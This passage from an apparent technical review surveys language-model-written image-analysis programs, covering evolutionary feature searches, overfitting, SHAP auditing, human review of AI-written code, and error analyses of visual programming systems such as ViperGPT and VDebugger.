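Two further tests on population density show what the language model contributes. Mall and colleagues first removed the description of the problem from the prompts, so that the model didn't know it was estimating population. The error in the familiar region rose from 0.378 to 0.514, about the same as for random search. They then replaced the names of the available functions with meaningless ones and removed their descriptions. The error rose to 0.719, worse than always predicting the average. (The paper's table for these tests appears to have its two column headings swapped.)

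Other parts of the system mattered less. Evolution alone, with programs that returned a single estimate, gave an error of 0.430. Returning a list of features for a regression to combine reduced it to 0.405, the critic to 0.398 and the simplifier to 0.378. The simplifier helped more than the critic. Mall and colleagues suggest that removing irrelevant features stops the language model from building on them. A regression with fewer features is also less likely to fit noise.

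They conclude from the test with meaningless names that older search methods, which combine functions without using their meaning, would do poorly on such problems. But they tested only a language model without its main advantage, not a method designed to work without a language model.

### Evolution without a language model

In *Evolutionary design of explainable algorithms for biomedical image segmentation*, Cortacero, McKenzie and colleagues (2023) used Kartezio, a method that searches for whole programs, to find and outline cells in microscope images. Kartezio represents a program as a list of whole numbers. Some numbers select functions from a library of 42 image-processing operations, others give the functions' settings, and others determine which output feeds into which function. The search changes the numbers and keeps versions that better outline the cells in the training images.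 The user can fix the last step in advance, such as a standard algorithm for separating touching cells.

The researchers first trained Kartezio on sets of 1 to 89 images of nerve cells and tested it on 11 others. With six training images, its average score matched that of Mask R-CNN, a neural network trained on all 89. Three images were enough to match StarDist, another neural network. Cellpose, a network designed for cells, scored 0.91, while Kartezio's best program scored 0.89. The 0.89 is inflated because it is the best test score among many programs, 35 for each training set size. Training on more than 30 images brought no noticeable improvement.

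In a second test, on cell nuclei in images of melanoma tissue, Kartezio trained on 12 images and beat the general version of Cellpose, which had no training on this tissue. The result therefore mainly shows the value of a few relevant examples. One of Kartezio's programs used four operations before the final separation step and processed an image in a hundredth of a second on a laptop.

Kartezio can succeed without information about what its functions mean because its search is much narrower than DiSciPLE's. Its library is small, its operations fit together, and a fixed last step performs part of the task. *Optimization of Precipitate Segmentation Through Linear Genetic Programming of Image Processing* (2026) narrows the search further for images of materials. Its programs are sequences of operations that each take one image and return one image, so every candidate is valid.

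A person can read these pipelines, but they don't show why each operation is there. Kartezio also produces outlines rather than named measurements, so it could supply the mask for a feature program. A language model is more useful for deciding what to measure, because it can narrow the search using knowledge such as the fact that population depends on housing.

### Generated features for video games

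*Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies generated features to software agents that learn by trial and error. Its system, iTRACE, takes images of a skiing game, a grid world and a simulated motorway. One model chooses the features, such as the positions of the skier and the next gate, and another writes code to measure them. The code works on masks from Segment Anything, a neural segmentation model. A small decision tree then uses the measurements to choose the agent's actions.

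The researchers generated the code 50 times and ran every version on 100 images. They discarded versions that crashed or always returned the same values, grouped the rest by identical outputs and took their code from the largest group. This removes occasional mistakes but would not remove a mistake that most versions share.

The resulting agents scored close to agents that used a neural network from start to finish. But the generated code was too slow for training, so the researchers trained a small neural network to imitate it. This network ran about 20,000 times faster than the code. They tested it against the code's outputs, not against independently measured positions. The final agent has a readable tree, but the tree's inputs are the network's estimates of named quantities, as in a concept bottleneck model. To trace a decision back to pixels, a person would have to rerun the original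 code and assume that the network matched its output on that image.

### Newer searches on medical images and visual puzzles

None of these searches tests whether a feature program's measurements are right, only whether they help with the final task. *NEURO-GUARD* (2025), a system for medical diagnosis, adds such a test. It compares the region that the generated code finds with one that a person has marked:

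overlap = area that both include / area that either includes

For the notched scar with a shadow in the notch, the two masks share 8,000 pixels and together cover 10,000, so the overlap is 0.80. This score could reveal the faulty mask even if the classifier still gave the right diagnosis. NEURO-GUARD then uses an entropy rule to decide whether to revise the code. The rule is odd as published because it sends low-entropy code back for revision, and code that found the right region every time would have zero entropy.

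*VisualCoding* (Liu, Jin and Li, 2026) searched for programs that answer questions about images, such as jigsaws, mazes and instrument dials. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote one program for each of 69 types of question, using about 21 labelled examples per type. Unlike the language model in the scar study, Gemini received the result for each example and intermediate images that showed where a calculation went wrong. Once finished, the programs were not changed.

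Each program returns its answer along with diagnostic values, such as the strength of a repeating pattern. A rule fitted to the training examples uses these values to accept or reject the answer. If it rejects the answer, an ordinary agent takes over. For types of question without a good enough program, the system uses written advice or the ordinary agent.

VisualCoding averaged 76.1% across four benchmarks. The same model scored 66.8% as an agent that could write and run code for each question, and 61.0% when it predicted answers directly.

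| Type of question | Agent with tools | VisualCoding |
|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw puzzles | 4.4% | 95.0% |
| Reading text | 55.6% | 87.5% |
| Mazes | 88.1% | 100.0% |
| Locating a described object | 44.1% | 58.1% |
| Visual search | 66.9% | 67.8% |
| Reading instruments | 22.7% | 25.0% |

Jigsaws account for about 60% of the total gain on this benchmark. They suit code well because a program can compare the colours along every pair of edges and then search for the best arrangement. VisualCoding gained almost nothing on reading instruments, which is closer to the measurements that a scientist or doctor needs.

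### When a search beats a single attempt

Most of DiSciPLE's improvement over a single program required more than repeated guessing. A single program had a population error of 0.537. Random search, which made as many language model calls as evolution but didn't build on earlier programs, reduced the error to 0.512, while the full system reduced it to 0.378. Similarly, in the scar search, mixing up the feedback between programs removed the benefit of later rounds.

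Feedback helped less in VisualCoding. Liu and colleagues repeated the search with and without information about earlier attempts, for five types of question on each of two benchmarks. Feedback raised accuracy from 73.5% to 75.9% on TIR-Bench (about 18 more correct answers) and from 46.0% to 46.6% on the other benchmark (about two more).

In another version tested on TIR-Bench, the model received the best program so far and its overall results, but not its results on individual examples or images of its errors. This version scored 69.7%, lower than independent attempts. Perhaps the model kept revising a poor program without knowing what was wrong with it, and would have done better to start again. Overall scores did help in the scar search, but the language model there was also told how important each feature was.

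Searching can help most when the right rule isn't common knowledge. Mall and colleagues chose their satellite problems partly because nobody knows the true relationships, so the language model couldn't recall them. LeaPR's experiments include no comparison with features from a single prompt, so they can't show how much its search added.

### How a search overfits

Readable code can overfit too. In *CVEvolve*, Du, Yin and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 develop image-processing programs for X-ray experiments. One task was to find Bragg peaks, bright spots that reveal the structure of a crystal. The researchers used one labelled image for development and kept another out of the search. They scored each program by F1, which has a maximum of 1.

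F1 on the development image kept rising until it was almost 1, but F1 on the held-out image peaked in round 5 and fell sharply after round 9. The later programs had adapted to details of a single image. Each image combined half of the measurements from the same sample, so the programs failed to generalise even without a new sample or instrument.

A larger development set prevented this in another task, measuring how far one image had shifted relative to another. The agent had about 730 development pairs. Its best program had an average error of 0.11 pixels on those pairs and 0.12 on held-out pairs.

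A standard result shows how the number of programs and the number of images affect the problem. If someone fixes K programs in advance and picks the one with the highest accuracy on n validation images, then on average

validation accuracy − true accuracy ≤ √(ln K / 2n)

With 12 programs and 80 images, as in the scar search, the limit is about 12 percentage points. With 1,500 programs, it is 21 points for 80 images and 3 points for 4,000 images. The actual difference is usually smaller, because similar programs make similar mistakes. But it can exceed the limit in these searches, because the language model writes new programs in response to earlier scores.

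Checks that reuse the development data only partly protect against overfitting. VisualCoding tests its rule for accepting answers by leaving out one training example at a time and refitting the rule. It doesn't rewrite the program each time, so the left-out example has still influenced the program. Liu and colleagues warn that passing this check doesn't guarantee an improvement on new questions.

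A held-out image is also no longer an independent test once researchers use it to choose a program. Du and colleagues selected the round-5 program because it had the best held-out F1 score, 0.788. The original method scored 0.298. The improvement is too large to be explained by choosing among a few rounds, but 0.788 is probably a little too high. An unbiased estimate would have needed a third labelled image that wasn't used to choose the program.

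## Case studies and user studies of tracing an error to a measurement

A program search keeps whichever features raise its score, even if they measure the wrong part of the picture. Someone who reads the features should be able to notice this, as Poesia and Sampaio did with photographs of birds. But experiments on transparent models and code review suggest that many readers would miss the mistake unless they were looking for it.

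### A land bird on water

Waterbirds is a set of photographs for testing whether a classifier recognises birds or only their surroundings. Its two classes are land birds and water birds. The background usually matches the class, but some land birds appear against water and some water birds against land.

Poesia and Sampaio trained a classifier on bird photographs using GPT-5 mini and F2, their method for collecting features in rounds. On validation photographs, it correctly classified 100% of land birds on land but only 84% of those on water. For the first misclassified land bird on water, they listed the three features with the highest SHAP values.

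| What the feature measures, according to its description | SHAP value |
|---|---|
| Average colour saturation in the centre of the image | 0.044 |
| Ratio of blue to green in the centre, as a sign of vegetation | 0.042 |
| Share of central pixels that are clearly green ("vegetation patches") | 0.030 |

Two of the three features measure vegetation. GPT-5 mini had also written features for the bird itself, such as the share of reddish pixels in the centre, which it described as a "bird color cue", but the forest did not use them.

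A reader can see the fault without following the 500 decision trees, because the amount of greenery in a picture shouldn't decide what kind of bird it shows. A model with the same fault that predicted directly from the image would provide no list of measurements to check.

Writing the features as code did not prevent the fault. F2 favours features that predict the training labels, and the background predicts them well in this collection. One of the published F2 prompts for colour images lists a "vegetation cue" among the existing features, with about average importance.

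Poesia and Sampaio explain only one photograph and give no results for water birds on land. They also knew about the background problem beforehand, because the collection was designed to produce it.

Poesia and Sampaio started with less information in a second case, a classifier that separates human writing from AI writing with an F1 score of 98.8 out of 100. Two of its three most important features were the share of quotation marks that are curly and the share of characters inside parentheses. Human texts mostly used only curly or only straight quotation marks, while AI texts often mixed them. The researchers had not suspected this difference before they discovered it from the feature list.

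### What the list of features leaves out

A SHAP ranking can understate a fault when several features measure nearly the same thing, because SHAP splits the credit among them. In the bird example, the SHAP values of the two vegetation features add up to 0.072, so vegetation as a group mattered more than saturation.

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested whether practitioners notice this kind of problem. They added common faults to census data and asked 11 data scientists to investigate a model with SHAP or a similar tool. Only 3 noticed that two features contained the same information, and only 1 noticed duplicate names for a single category. The researchers also surveyed 197 data scientists, who tended to favour deploying the model even when its explanations were nonsense, though the more experienced ones did so less. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi,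 Balaji and colleagues, 2026), a later study of 23 data scientists, also found that experts used such tools more cautiously than novices.

A high rank doesn't show that a feature is valid, either. Saturation at the centre of the photograph ranked first for the misclassified bird, but the centre contains both bird and background, so the number could reflect either. Likewise, the "bird color cue" would count a reddish riverbank.

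Features can also interact in ways that individual SHAP values don't show. *InstaSHAP* (2025) suggests training a simpler model that adds up one contribution per feature. If this model is much less accurate than the original, the SHAP values need to be interpreted more cautiously.

Readers may also trust a feature's description without checking its code. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) cites an analysis of OpenAI's early Codex model that found some names in its code indicated the wrong algorithm. A misleading description may be worse than none. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments in which uninformative explanations made people worse at predicting an image classifier's decisions.

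Reading all the code would avoid this problem, but a LeaPR chess model can have as many as 50,000 lines. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) gave software practitioners up to 10 minutes to review a file of about 77 lines. At that pace, 50,000 lines would take 108 hours. A program with 15 features of 30 lines each would take about an hour. A reader can use SHAP values to find the few functions behind one error, but may then leave unread the features that matter only in rare photographs.

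### Experiments with transparent models

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 people to test whether seeing how a model works helps people correct its mistakes. Participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a formula. Some could see the formula, and others saw only its answers. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms.

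People who saw a formula with only two features were the best at predicting its answers. But in the first two experiments, people who could see the formula corrected its mistake less than people who couldn't. The published test statistics imply these approximate differences for the three-bathroom apartment, in standard deviations. A positive number means seeing the formula led to less correction.

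| Experiment | People compared | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1: New York prices | 998 | 0.19 |
| 2: Prices scaled down to typical US levels | 598 | 0.34 |
| 3: People made their own estimate first | 802 | 0.01 |
| 4: No warning about the unusual apartment | 397 | 0.37 |
| 4: With a warning | 403 | 0.00 |

These effects are small to moderate. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers distracted people from the odd combination of rooms, which would explain why a warning removed the difference.

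The researchers had designed the test by reading the formula, seeing that it overvalued bathrooms, and choosing apartments to exploit this. The formula therefore helped people looking for a failure, even though it hindered people trying to price an apartment. For a feature program, this suggests having someone audit the code before use instead of relying on clinicians to notice faults while they treat patients. Clinicians could also record their own judgement first, and the software could warn them about unusual measurements. But the participants were laypeople working with house prices, so the size of the effect may not carry over to medical images.

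Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied false cues like the background in Waterbirds. They asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some saw explanations of its predictions, such as maps of the pixels that influenced it. Only one group knew that the classifier might rely on a false cue. None of the three types of explanation helped the other group detect the problem. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some methods may reveal unknown cues after all.

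Feature programs may make a false cue easier to identify than a map of influential pixels does. The word "vegetation" in a description suggests the cue, whereas someone reading the map has to guess what the model is using. None of these experiments tested that advantage.

People may misunderstand a model even when its explanation is faithful. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 200 people predicted a simulated AI's decisions from highlighted sections of a graph. Even when the highlights were completely correct, only some participants did much better than chance. Some who predicted well still described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI was using.

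### How well people review AI-written code

Khojah and colleagues tested 32 practitioners with an eye tracker. They planted faults in four files and labelled some passages as AI-written, although people had written all the code. Practitioners looked at a passage for up to 60% longer when it had the label, but they didn't scan it more thoroughly. The study did not measure how many faults the practitioners found.

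A clinician might read only a plain-language description of the code. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, gave ten marketing and sales professionals descriptions of eight AI-written data analyses. They offered the participants bonuses for finding flaws and warned them that the AI often made mistakes. All ten still missed some serious flaws, and they noticed explicit errors more often than omissions.

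In a second survey, of 18 people, Virk and Liu set out the steps of an analysis more clearly. Eight of the nine people who saw only these steps noticed that the analysis had tested one price instead of a range, compared with five of ten who had read ordinary paragraphs. Only four of nine noticed when each step also came with alternative methods. The samples are small, but participants asked for graphs and concrete results, which supports showing clinicians the mask as well as a description.

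People may be better at repairing a fault once they know it exists. Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, inserted small bugs into working AI-written code for an introductory programming class. Across 2,636 sessions with 917 students, the students' next attempts succeeded more often after an inserted bug than after a failure caused by their own prompt. But the students already knew from failing tests that the code was wrong. A silent error in a feature program makes a test fail only if someone has written one that covers it.

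The amount of code also affects review. Developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reported that AI-assisted work increased the review burden, which can lead to fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews.

Language models can also review code, and its length is less of an obstacle for them. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI-written reviews of research papers. One AI reviewer had found a problem in a paper's code that could invalidate the paper's main data. The scientist assessing that review commented that a human reviewer would not have opened the code.

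AI reviewers also miss errors. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes tests on Python functions with one planted bug each, in which detection ranged from 0% to 100%. The reviewers did well when the code itself revealed the bug, but could miss a violation of an outside convention, such as a rule for calculating insurance premiums. An AI reviewer might therefore catch swapped colour channels but not notice that a scar program never measures the original wound. Adding a human doesn't necessarily solve this. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which AI-written reviews helped expert developers find additional minor issues but no additional serious ones, and saved no time.

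### Checks for a reviewer

Drawing each mask over its photograph tests the step that can spoil every later measurement. If a fault affects a share f of photographs, the chance that a random sample of n photographs includes at least one example is

chance = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

A reviewer who checks 60 randomly chosen overlays has a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a fault that affects 5% of photographs. If the fault affects only 1%, the reviewer needs about 300 overlays for the same chance. It also makes sense to look at the photographs with the most extreme measurements. Some features use a fixed region instead of a mask. For example, the sample code in LeaPR's prompts defines the centre as the middle half of the width and height. Drawing that rectangle on a bird photograph would show how much background it includes.

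A reviewer can test the code itself on synthetic images with known answers. LeaPR's "bright spot" function, which returns about 10% for almost any photograph, correctly returns 5% on a black image with 5% white pixels, but returns 0 on one with 30% white pixels. The threshold is then white itself, and no pixel can be brighter. A reviewer can also double a shape's width and height, which should multiply its area by four, double its perimeter and leave its solidity almost unchanged. Software can generate more such tests.

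Deleting a feature shows whether the classifier depends on it, as in ScaFE's deletion test. The reviewer can blank out the feature's values in the finished classifier or remove the feature and retrain. Baer and colleagues note that results can depend on how researchers alter the features and can conflict between versions of the test. Features can also overlap, so if the reviewer deletes one vegetation feature from the bird classifier, the other can take its place and accuracy may hardly change. A better test would delete every vegetation feature, retrain, and check whether accuracy on land birds on water rises above 84%. Poesia and Sampaio do not report trying this.

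Changing one property of an image at a time tests for a false cue directly. Adebayo and colleagues take images that the model doesn't assign to a particular class, add the suspected cue, and calculate

spurious score = images that switch to that class / all images tested

If a reviewer changes the background from land to water in 100 correctly classified images of land birds, and the model then classifies 16 of them as water birds, the score is 0.16. Adebayo and colleagues count a model as relying on the background cue if it scores above 0.85 and as normal if it scores below 0.1, so this would be partial reliance. Before editing any images, a reviewer can look for existing ones in which the cue and the correct label disagree. *UNMASK* (2026) uses this first step for text classifiers.

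The same test works on direct prediction, but it shows only that the answer changed. With a feature program, the reviewer can also see which measurements changed. If the "bird color cue" changes when only the background is different, the cue depends on the background.

All four checks can miss a measurement that nobody thought to include. To find such an omission, a reviewer could list what a clinician would need to know, before opening the program, and then look for each item in the code. For keloids, the list would start with the edge of the original wound.

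## Error analyses of programs written for each question

A feature program needs to be checked only once, because the same program runs on every later photograph. Each visual program would need its own check, because a language model writes a new one for each question. Researchers have instead examined samples of these programs and the records of their runs. The records often show where a wrong answer came from. But many right answers came from wrong programs, and in some cases the program did not produce the answer at all.

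### From a question to a record

VisProg, the system in *Visual Programming*, gives GPT-3 some example questions, each with a human-written program. GPT-3 then writes a program for a new question without receiving the image. Each line of the program calls one of 20 functions. Some run neural networks, such as an object detector, while others crop images, count boxes or evaluate a Python expression.

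In one VisProg example, the question is whether the vehicle is in the top of the image. The program crops the top of the image, runs the detector on the crop, counts the vehicles and returns "yes" if the count is above zero. VisProg saves the result of each line under a name and adds a picture of the line's inputs and outputs to a page for the user.

Gupta and Kembhavi used these pages to improve their instructions. For example, they replaced "item" with "kitchen appliance" to give the detector a better description. On a task of finding and naming people and objects, rewording raised the F1 score from 63.7% to 75.7%. They tested the new wording on the same images that had guided it, so the gain shows that the pages help with diagnosis but doesn't measure how well the system would do on new requests.

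ViperGPT uses ordinary Python, including loops and conditions. Its prompt lists the available functions with their inputs, descriptions and some examples, but not the functions' code.

| Function | What it returns | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| `find` | Boxes around the named objects | Neural detector |
| `verify_property` | Whether an object has a property, such as being blue | Neural matching of image and text |
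| `simple_query` | A short answer about the image | BLIP-2, a vision-language model |
| `compute_depth` | The typical relative depth of a region | Neural depth estimator |
| `llm_query` | An answer to a question in text | GPT-3 |
| `distance` | The gap between two boxes, in pixels | Arithmetic |

Surís and colleagues argue that this design guarantees faithfulness "by construction", because the program builds the answer from values that anyone can inspect. The argument holds for the Python steps but not for the computation inside neural functions such as the muffin detector.

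### Which animal is larger?

Suppose someone asks whether the dog or the cat in a photograph is larger. A program in ViperGPT's style could be:

```
patch = ImagePatch(image)
dog = patch.find("dog")[0]
cat = patch.find("cat")[0]
dog_area = dog.width * dog.height
cat_area = cat.width * cat.height
return "dog" if dog_area > cat_area else "cat"
```

| Step | Recorded value | Type of step |
|---|---|---|
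| Find dogs | One box, 200 by 150 pixels | Neural guess |
| Find cats | One box, 200 by 160 pixels | Neural guess |
| Take the first box from each list | The same two boxes | Deterministic rule |
| Multiply width by height | 30,000 and 32,000 | Deterministic arithmetic |
| Compare the areas | "cat" | Deterministic arithmetic |

The arithmetic is correct, but the program compares the sizes of the animals' boxes in the picture, not of the animals themselves. If the dog is twice as far from the camera as the cat, each side of its box is half as long as it would be at the cat's distance, where the box would cover 120,000 pixels and the program would return "dog". The program could call `compute_depth` to check, but that would add another neural network estimate that could be wrong.

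The program also ignores how uncertain the boxes are. If the errors in the two areas are independent and follow a normal distribution, with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, then

P(the cat's box is really larger) = Φ(difference in area / √(σ₁² + σ₂²))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. With a standard deviation of 3,000 pixels for each area, this is Φ(2,000 / 4,243), or about 68%. A probabilistic program could report that figure or decline to answer, while the program above simply returns "cat". To calculate the probability, however, somebody must first measure how large the detector's errors usually are.

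Uncertainty also builds up over several steps. If a program needs five neural network predictions, each independently right 90% of the time, all five are right only 59% of the time.

### Faulty logic and faulty perception

A logic error is a fault in the program itself, while a perception error is a wrong output from a neural function that the program used properly. Stanic, Caelles and Tschannen (2024), in *Towards Truly Zero-shot Compositional Visual Reasoning with LLMs as Programmers*, give an example of a logic error. To find "the second person from the right", a program sorted the people from left to right and took the second in the list instead of the second last. In a row of five, it would return the fourth person from the right without any warning. Stanic and colleagues added ready-made functions for such tasks to reduce the spatial reasoning left to the language model.

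The more common kind of error varies by task. Gupta and Kembhavi inspected about 100 records for each task they studied. On GQA, a benchmark of multi-step questions about everyday photographs, wrong programs were the leading cause of error, affecting 16% of samples. For statements about pairs of images, they estimated that a better question-answering network could improve performance by up to 24%.

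*VDebugger* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) attributed 58% of errors to program logic and the rest to the vision models. The analysis covered 100 examples from each of three datasets, and the share of logic errors ranged from 49% to 62% across datasets. Most of the programs came from CodeLlama, a family of open models that write far worse code than current ones, so logic errors may now account for a smaller share.

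Errors in a program can be hard to separate from errors in the vision model it calls. *Self Training Large Language Models for Improved Visual Program Synthesis* (2024) points out that a vision model may correctly answer "is the car blue?" but fail on "is the car not blue?" A program that uses the second question is logically sound but unsuited to the model. The wrong output comes from the vision model, but a programmer could fix it by changing the program to ask whether the car is blue and reverse the answer.

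### Right answers from wrong programs

A correct answer doesn't show that the program was correct. In *Visual Unit Tests for More Robust Visual Programming*, Panagopoulou, Zhou and colleagues (2024) report a check of 100 CodeLlama programs that had answered GQA questions correctly. People judged 33% of the programs to be wrong. (The paper's introduction gives 33% as the share that were right, but its other figures fit the abstract, which gives it as the share that were wrong.)

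Wu and colleagues made a similar check of 100 programs from each of four datasets.

| Dataset | Form of the answer | Wrong programs among those with matching answers |
|---|---|---|
| TallyQA | Number | 13% |
| GQA | Word or short phrase | 16% |
| RefCOCO | Box around an object | 19% |
| NLVRv2 | True or false | 40% |

The high figure for true-or-false answers is what one would expect from chance. Let w be the share of programs that are wrong, and c the chance that a wrong program still gives the right answer. If correct programs always answer correctly, then

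share of right answers that come from wrong programs = wc / (1 − w + wc)

If 40% of programs are faulty, they produce 25% of the correct answers when a faulty program answers correctly half the time, but only 3% when it does so one time in twenty. More faulty programs therefore go unnoticed when accuracy is the only measure and there are only two possible answers, as in the scar trials.

The estimates for GQA, 33% and 16%, differ partly because people can judge the same program differently. The supplement to the published version of the unit-test paper, *ViUniT* (2025), reports a separate check in which two graders with at least three years of Python experience sorted programs into four grades. Their agreement beyond chance (kappa) was only 0.24.

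### Debugging from the record

VDebugger runs the program and records each line executed and each value that changed. A language model called the critic uses this record, rather than the code alone, to classify the program as correct or incorrect and mark any faulty part. A second language model, the refiner, rewrites that part.

In one example, the question is whether some skiers' jackets are the same colour. The record lists two different colours, but the program returns "yes". The critic can spot this contradiction without the photograph.

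Wu and colleagues trained the two models on pairs of working and broken programs. To make each pair, they removed part of a working program and had a language model fill the gap, sometimes blocking its most likely choice. They kept the pair if the new program gave a wrong answer. This produced about 47,700 pairs, though some of the "working" programs had reached the right answer by a wrong method.

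Debugging programs written by the smaller CodeLlama models produced its largest gain on GQA, where the score rose 3.2 points, from 43.1% to 46.3%. The gain averaged 1.9 points over six datasets for the 7-billion-parameter model. It reached 4.9 points on programs written by GPT-3.5. Two earlier debugging methods, which used the same small models without special training, lowered the average score.

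Access to the record helped much more with finding faults than with fixing them.

| Average over six datasets | Code only | Code and record |
|---|---|---|
| Critic correctly judges whether a program is right | 66.5% | 74.1% |
| Refiner fixes a wrong program | 30.7% | 31.8% |

The critic has no access to the image, which also limits the errors it can find. If the detector missed a skier, the rest of the record could still be consistent. VDebugger sometimes recovered from perception errors anyway by calling the vision model differently after an implausible answer.

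### Tests of the answer

A program written for a new question about an image cannot be tested against a known answer, so *PropTest* (Koo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) has a language model write tests of properties that any correct answer should have. For "What appliance is above the bananas?", the tests check that the answer is text and is one or two words long, and they call another language model to check that it names an appliance. The system adds these tests to the prompt before the model writes the program, then runs them on the result.

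With the language model Llama 3 8B, PropTest raised ViperGPT's accuracy on GQA by 6.0 points, to 46.1%. Almost all of the gain came from having the tests in the prompt, since accuracy was already 45.8% without running them. Writing down what a correct answer should look like seems to have helped the model write better code.

The tests caught few wrong answers, because many wrong answers have the right form. "Toaster" passes all three tests when the appliance is a microwave, and either answer to a yes-or-no question passes a test for "yes" or "no". The tests also rejected about 8% of the correct answers. A similar test for a scar program could check that solidity lies between 0 and 1, but if a shadowed notch caused the program to return a wrong value of 1.00, that value would still pass.

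### Tests with generated images

ViUniT, a method by Panagopoulou and colleagues, tests candidate programs on other images. A language model writes short image descriptions, each with the answer a correct program should give. The system picks a varied set of descriptions, and an image generator turns them into pictures. The system then runs several candidates on these pictures and keeps the one that passes the most tests.

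For the question "Are there any plastic tables in the picture?", one candidate program returned "yes" if the detector found either plastic or a table, which is a logic error. Another searched for "plastic table", which looks correct. Both returned "yes" for all five test images, although the right answer was "no" for two of them. In the second program, the detector had probably accepted something other than a plastic table. A reader of the code could easily miss this problem, but running the program on test images revealed it. A third program found the tables first, then checked whether each was plastic, and passed all five tests.

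Generated images can be wrong too. Three people checked 300 of the tests and found that the expected answer matched the picture in 75% of them. The most common fault was a missing object. Drawn shapes, such as the notched square used earlier to test solidity, avoid this problem because their measurements are known exactly, but they can't test whether a detector recognises plastic.

People who graded a sample of programs for GQA judged 77% fully correct without the tests and 86% with them. The share they judged incorrect fell from 14% to 5%. Panagopoulou and colleagues also report a 40% reduction in programs that were right for the wrong reason. The tests therefore improved the programs as well as the scores, but the graders' agreement was limited, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

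### When a crash leads to direct prediction

If a program crashes, many systems send the image and the question to a vision-language model and return its answer. This usually raises accuracy, but the saved program then does not show how the system got the answer.

PropTest also uses the fallback when an answer fails a test, so it sent 10.0% of GQA questions there, compared with 3.3% for ViperGPT. To check whether this explained the gain, Koo and colleagues turned the fallback off. PropTest still scored 43.8% to ViperGPT's 39.1%, so most of the improvement came from better programs.

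The 10.0% is a minimum, because programs can also fall back without crashing. Under PropTest's instructions for writing code, a program may not answer "Unknown" and should put the original question to the vision-language model if it can't find the answer. ViperGPT's prompt contains similar examples. In one, a program meant to check whether a backpack is to the right of a man passes the whole question to BLIP-2 if the detector finds no man. When a program falls back this way, it runs normally and leaves a complete record, but its answer is a direct prediction.

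Another example in ViperGPT's prompt is a program that looks for a black cup on top of a table. If none of the cups that the detector finds is on the table, the program returns the first cup in the list, so a user would receive a plausible box around the wrong cup and no sign of the failure.

The fallback also makes it hard to tell how much a new method has improved the programs. The table gives average accuracy across the three datasets in *ViUniT* for programs written by two small open models.

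| Method | CodeLlama | CodeGemma |
|---|---|---|
| One program, no fallback | 35.1% | 41.3% |
| Majority vote of five programs, no fallback | 43.3% | 45.5% |
| Best of five programs on five tests, no fallback | 48.7% | 50.6% |
| One program, with fallback | 48.3% | 47.4% |
| Majority vote of five programs, with fallback | 49.1% | 48.3% |
| Best of five programs on five tests, with fallback | 48.7% | 50.6% |

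Without the fallback, the tests beat a simple vote by about five points for both models. With the fallback, CodeGemma scored 2.3 points higher using the tests than using a vote, but CodeLlama scored slightly lower. For CodeLlama, a single program with a fallback scored about as well as five programs with five tests, but many of its answers did not come from a working program.

A system can avoid a misleading trace by recording whether each answer came from the program, a fallback inside the program, or a fallback after a crash. Developers could then report accuracy separately for each source. A hospital might prefer that the system give no answer rather than one without a trace.

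### How much the code contributes

Even when the program works, one neural function inside it may account for most of the success. *Analyzing Modular Approaches for Visual Question Decomposition* (Khandelwal, Pavlick and Sun, 2023) compared ViperGPT with BLIP-2, a model that ViperGPT calls and that can answer the same questions alone. ViperGPT led by an average of 8.7 points on two benchmarks when it used the functions that Surís and colleagues had chosen separately for each benchmark. It trailed by 0.8 points when it was given the full list of functions for every task.

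Khandelwal and colleagues then removed functions from ViperGPT. With BLIP-2 as its only neural function, it kept 95% of its average score on questions with free-form answers. With every function except BLIP-2, it kept 84%, so the functions could largely replace one another. They also replaced the program with a series of follow-up questions in plain English, which BLIP-2 answered one at a time. This method scored 92% as high as a comparable version of ViperGPT on free-form questions and did better than it on multiple-choice ones.

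Code helped more clearly in finding an object from a description such as "the second person from the right". On RefCOCO, which tests this, Stanic and colleagues' programs scored 51.2%, compared with 33.5% for a neural detector alone. On GQA, their programs scored 33.4%, while the vision-language model that the programs called scored 40.1% by itself. Code can easily sort bounding boxes by position, but many GQA questions depend on recognising what is in the picture.

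Surís and colleagues used RefCOCO to test more directly how much the programs depend on each function. They replaced one function at a time with an uninformative default, for example by making `find` return the whole image, and measured how far the score fell. Python operations were about as important as the vision functions.

The scores were hard to reproduce. Surís and colleagues reported 72.0% on RefCOCO, but Stanic and colleagues obtained 60.5% with the public code and the examples written for that dataset. Without those examples in the prompt, they obtained 46.7%, so a readable program doesn't by itself make the result repeatable.

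### Models that write image code while they reason

In ViperGPT, whatever the program returns is the answer. Newer models, such as the version of Gemini described earlier, run code partway through their reasoning instead. They also receive the image before writing the code, so they can adapt the code to the image. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained Thyme, an early open model of this kind, on about 500,000 examples and then improved it with reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. Thyme decides whether a question needs code. It can crop, enlarge or rotate the image, increase the contrast or do a calculation.

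Code crops and rotates images exactly as instructed, but a neural model estimates the coordinates and angles, so the result can still be wrong. For example, the code may rotate an image by 90 degrees when it needed 40. When Zhang and colleagues prepared training examples with rotated images, they found that existing models could not straighten most of them without being given the true angle.

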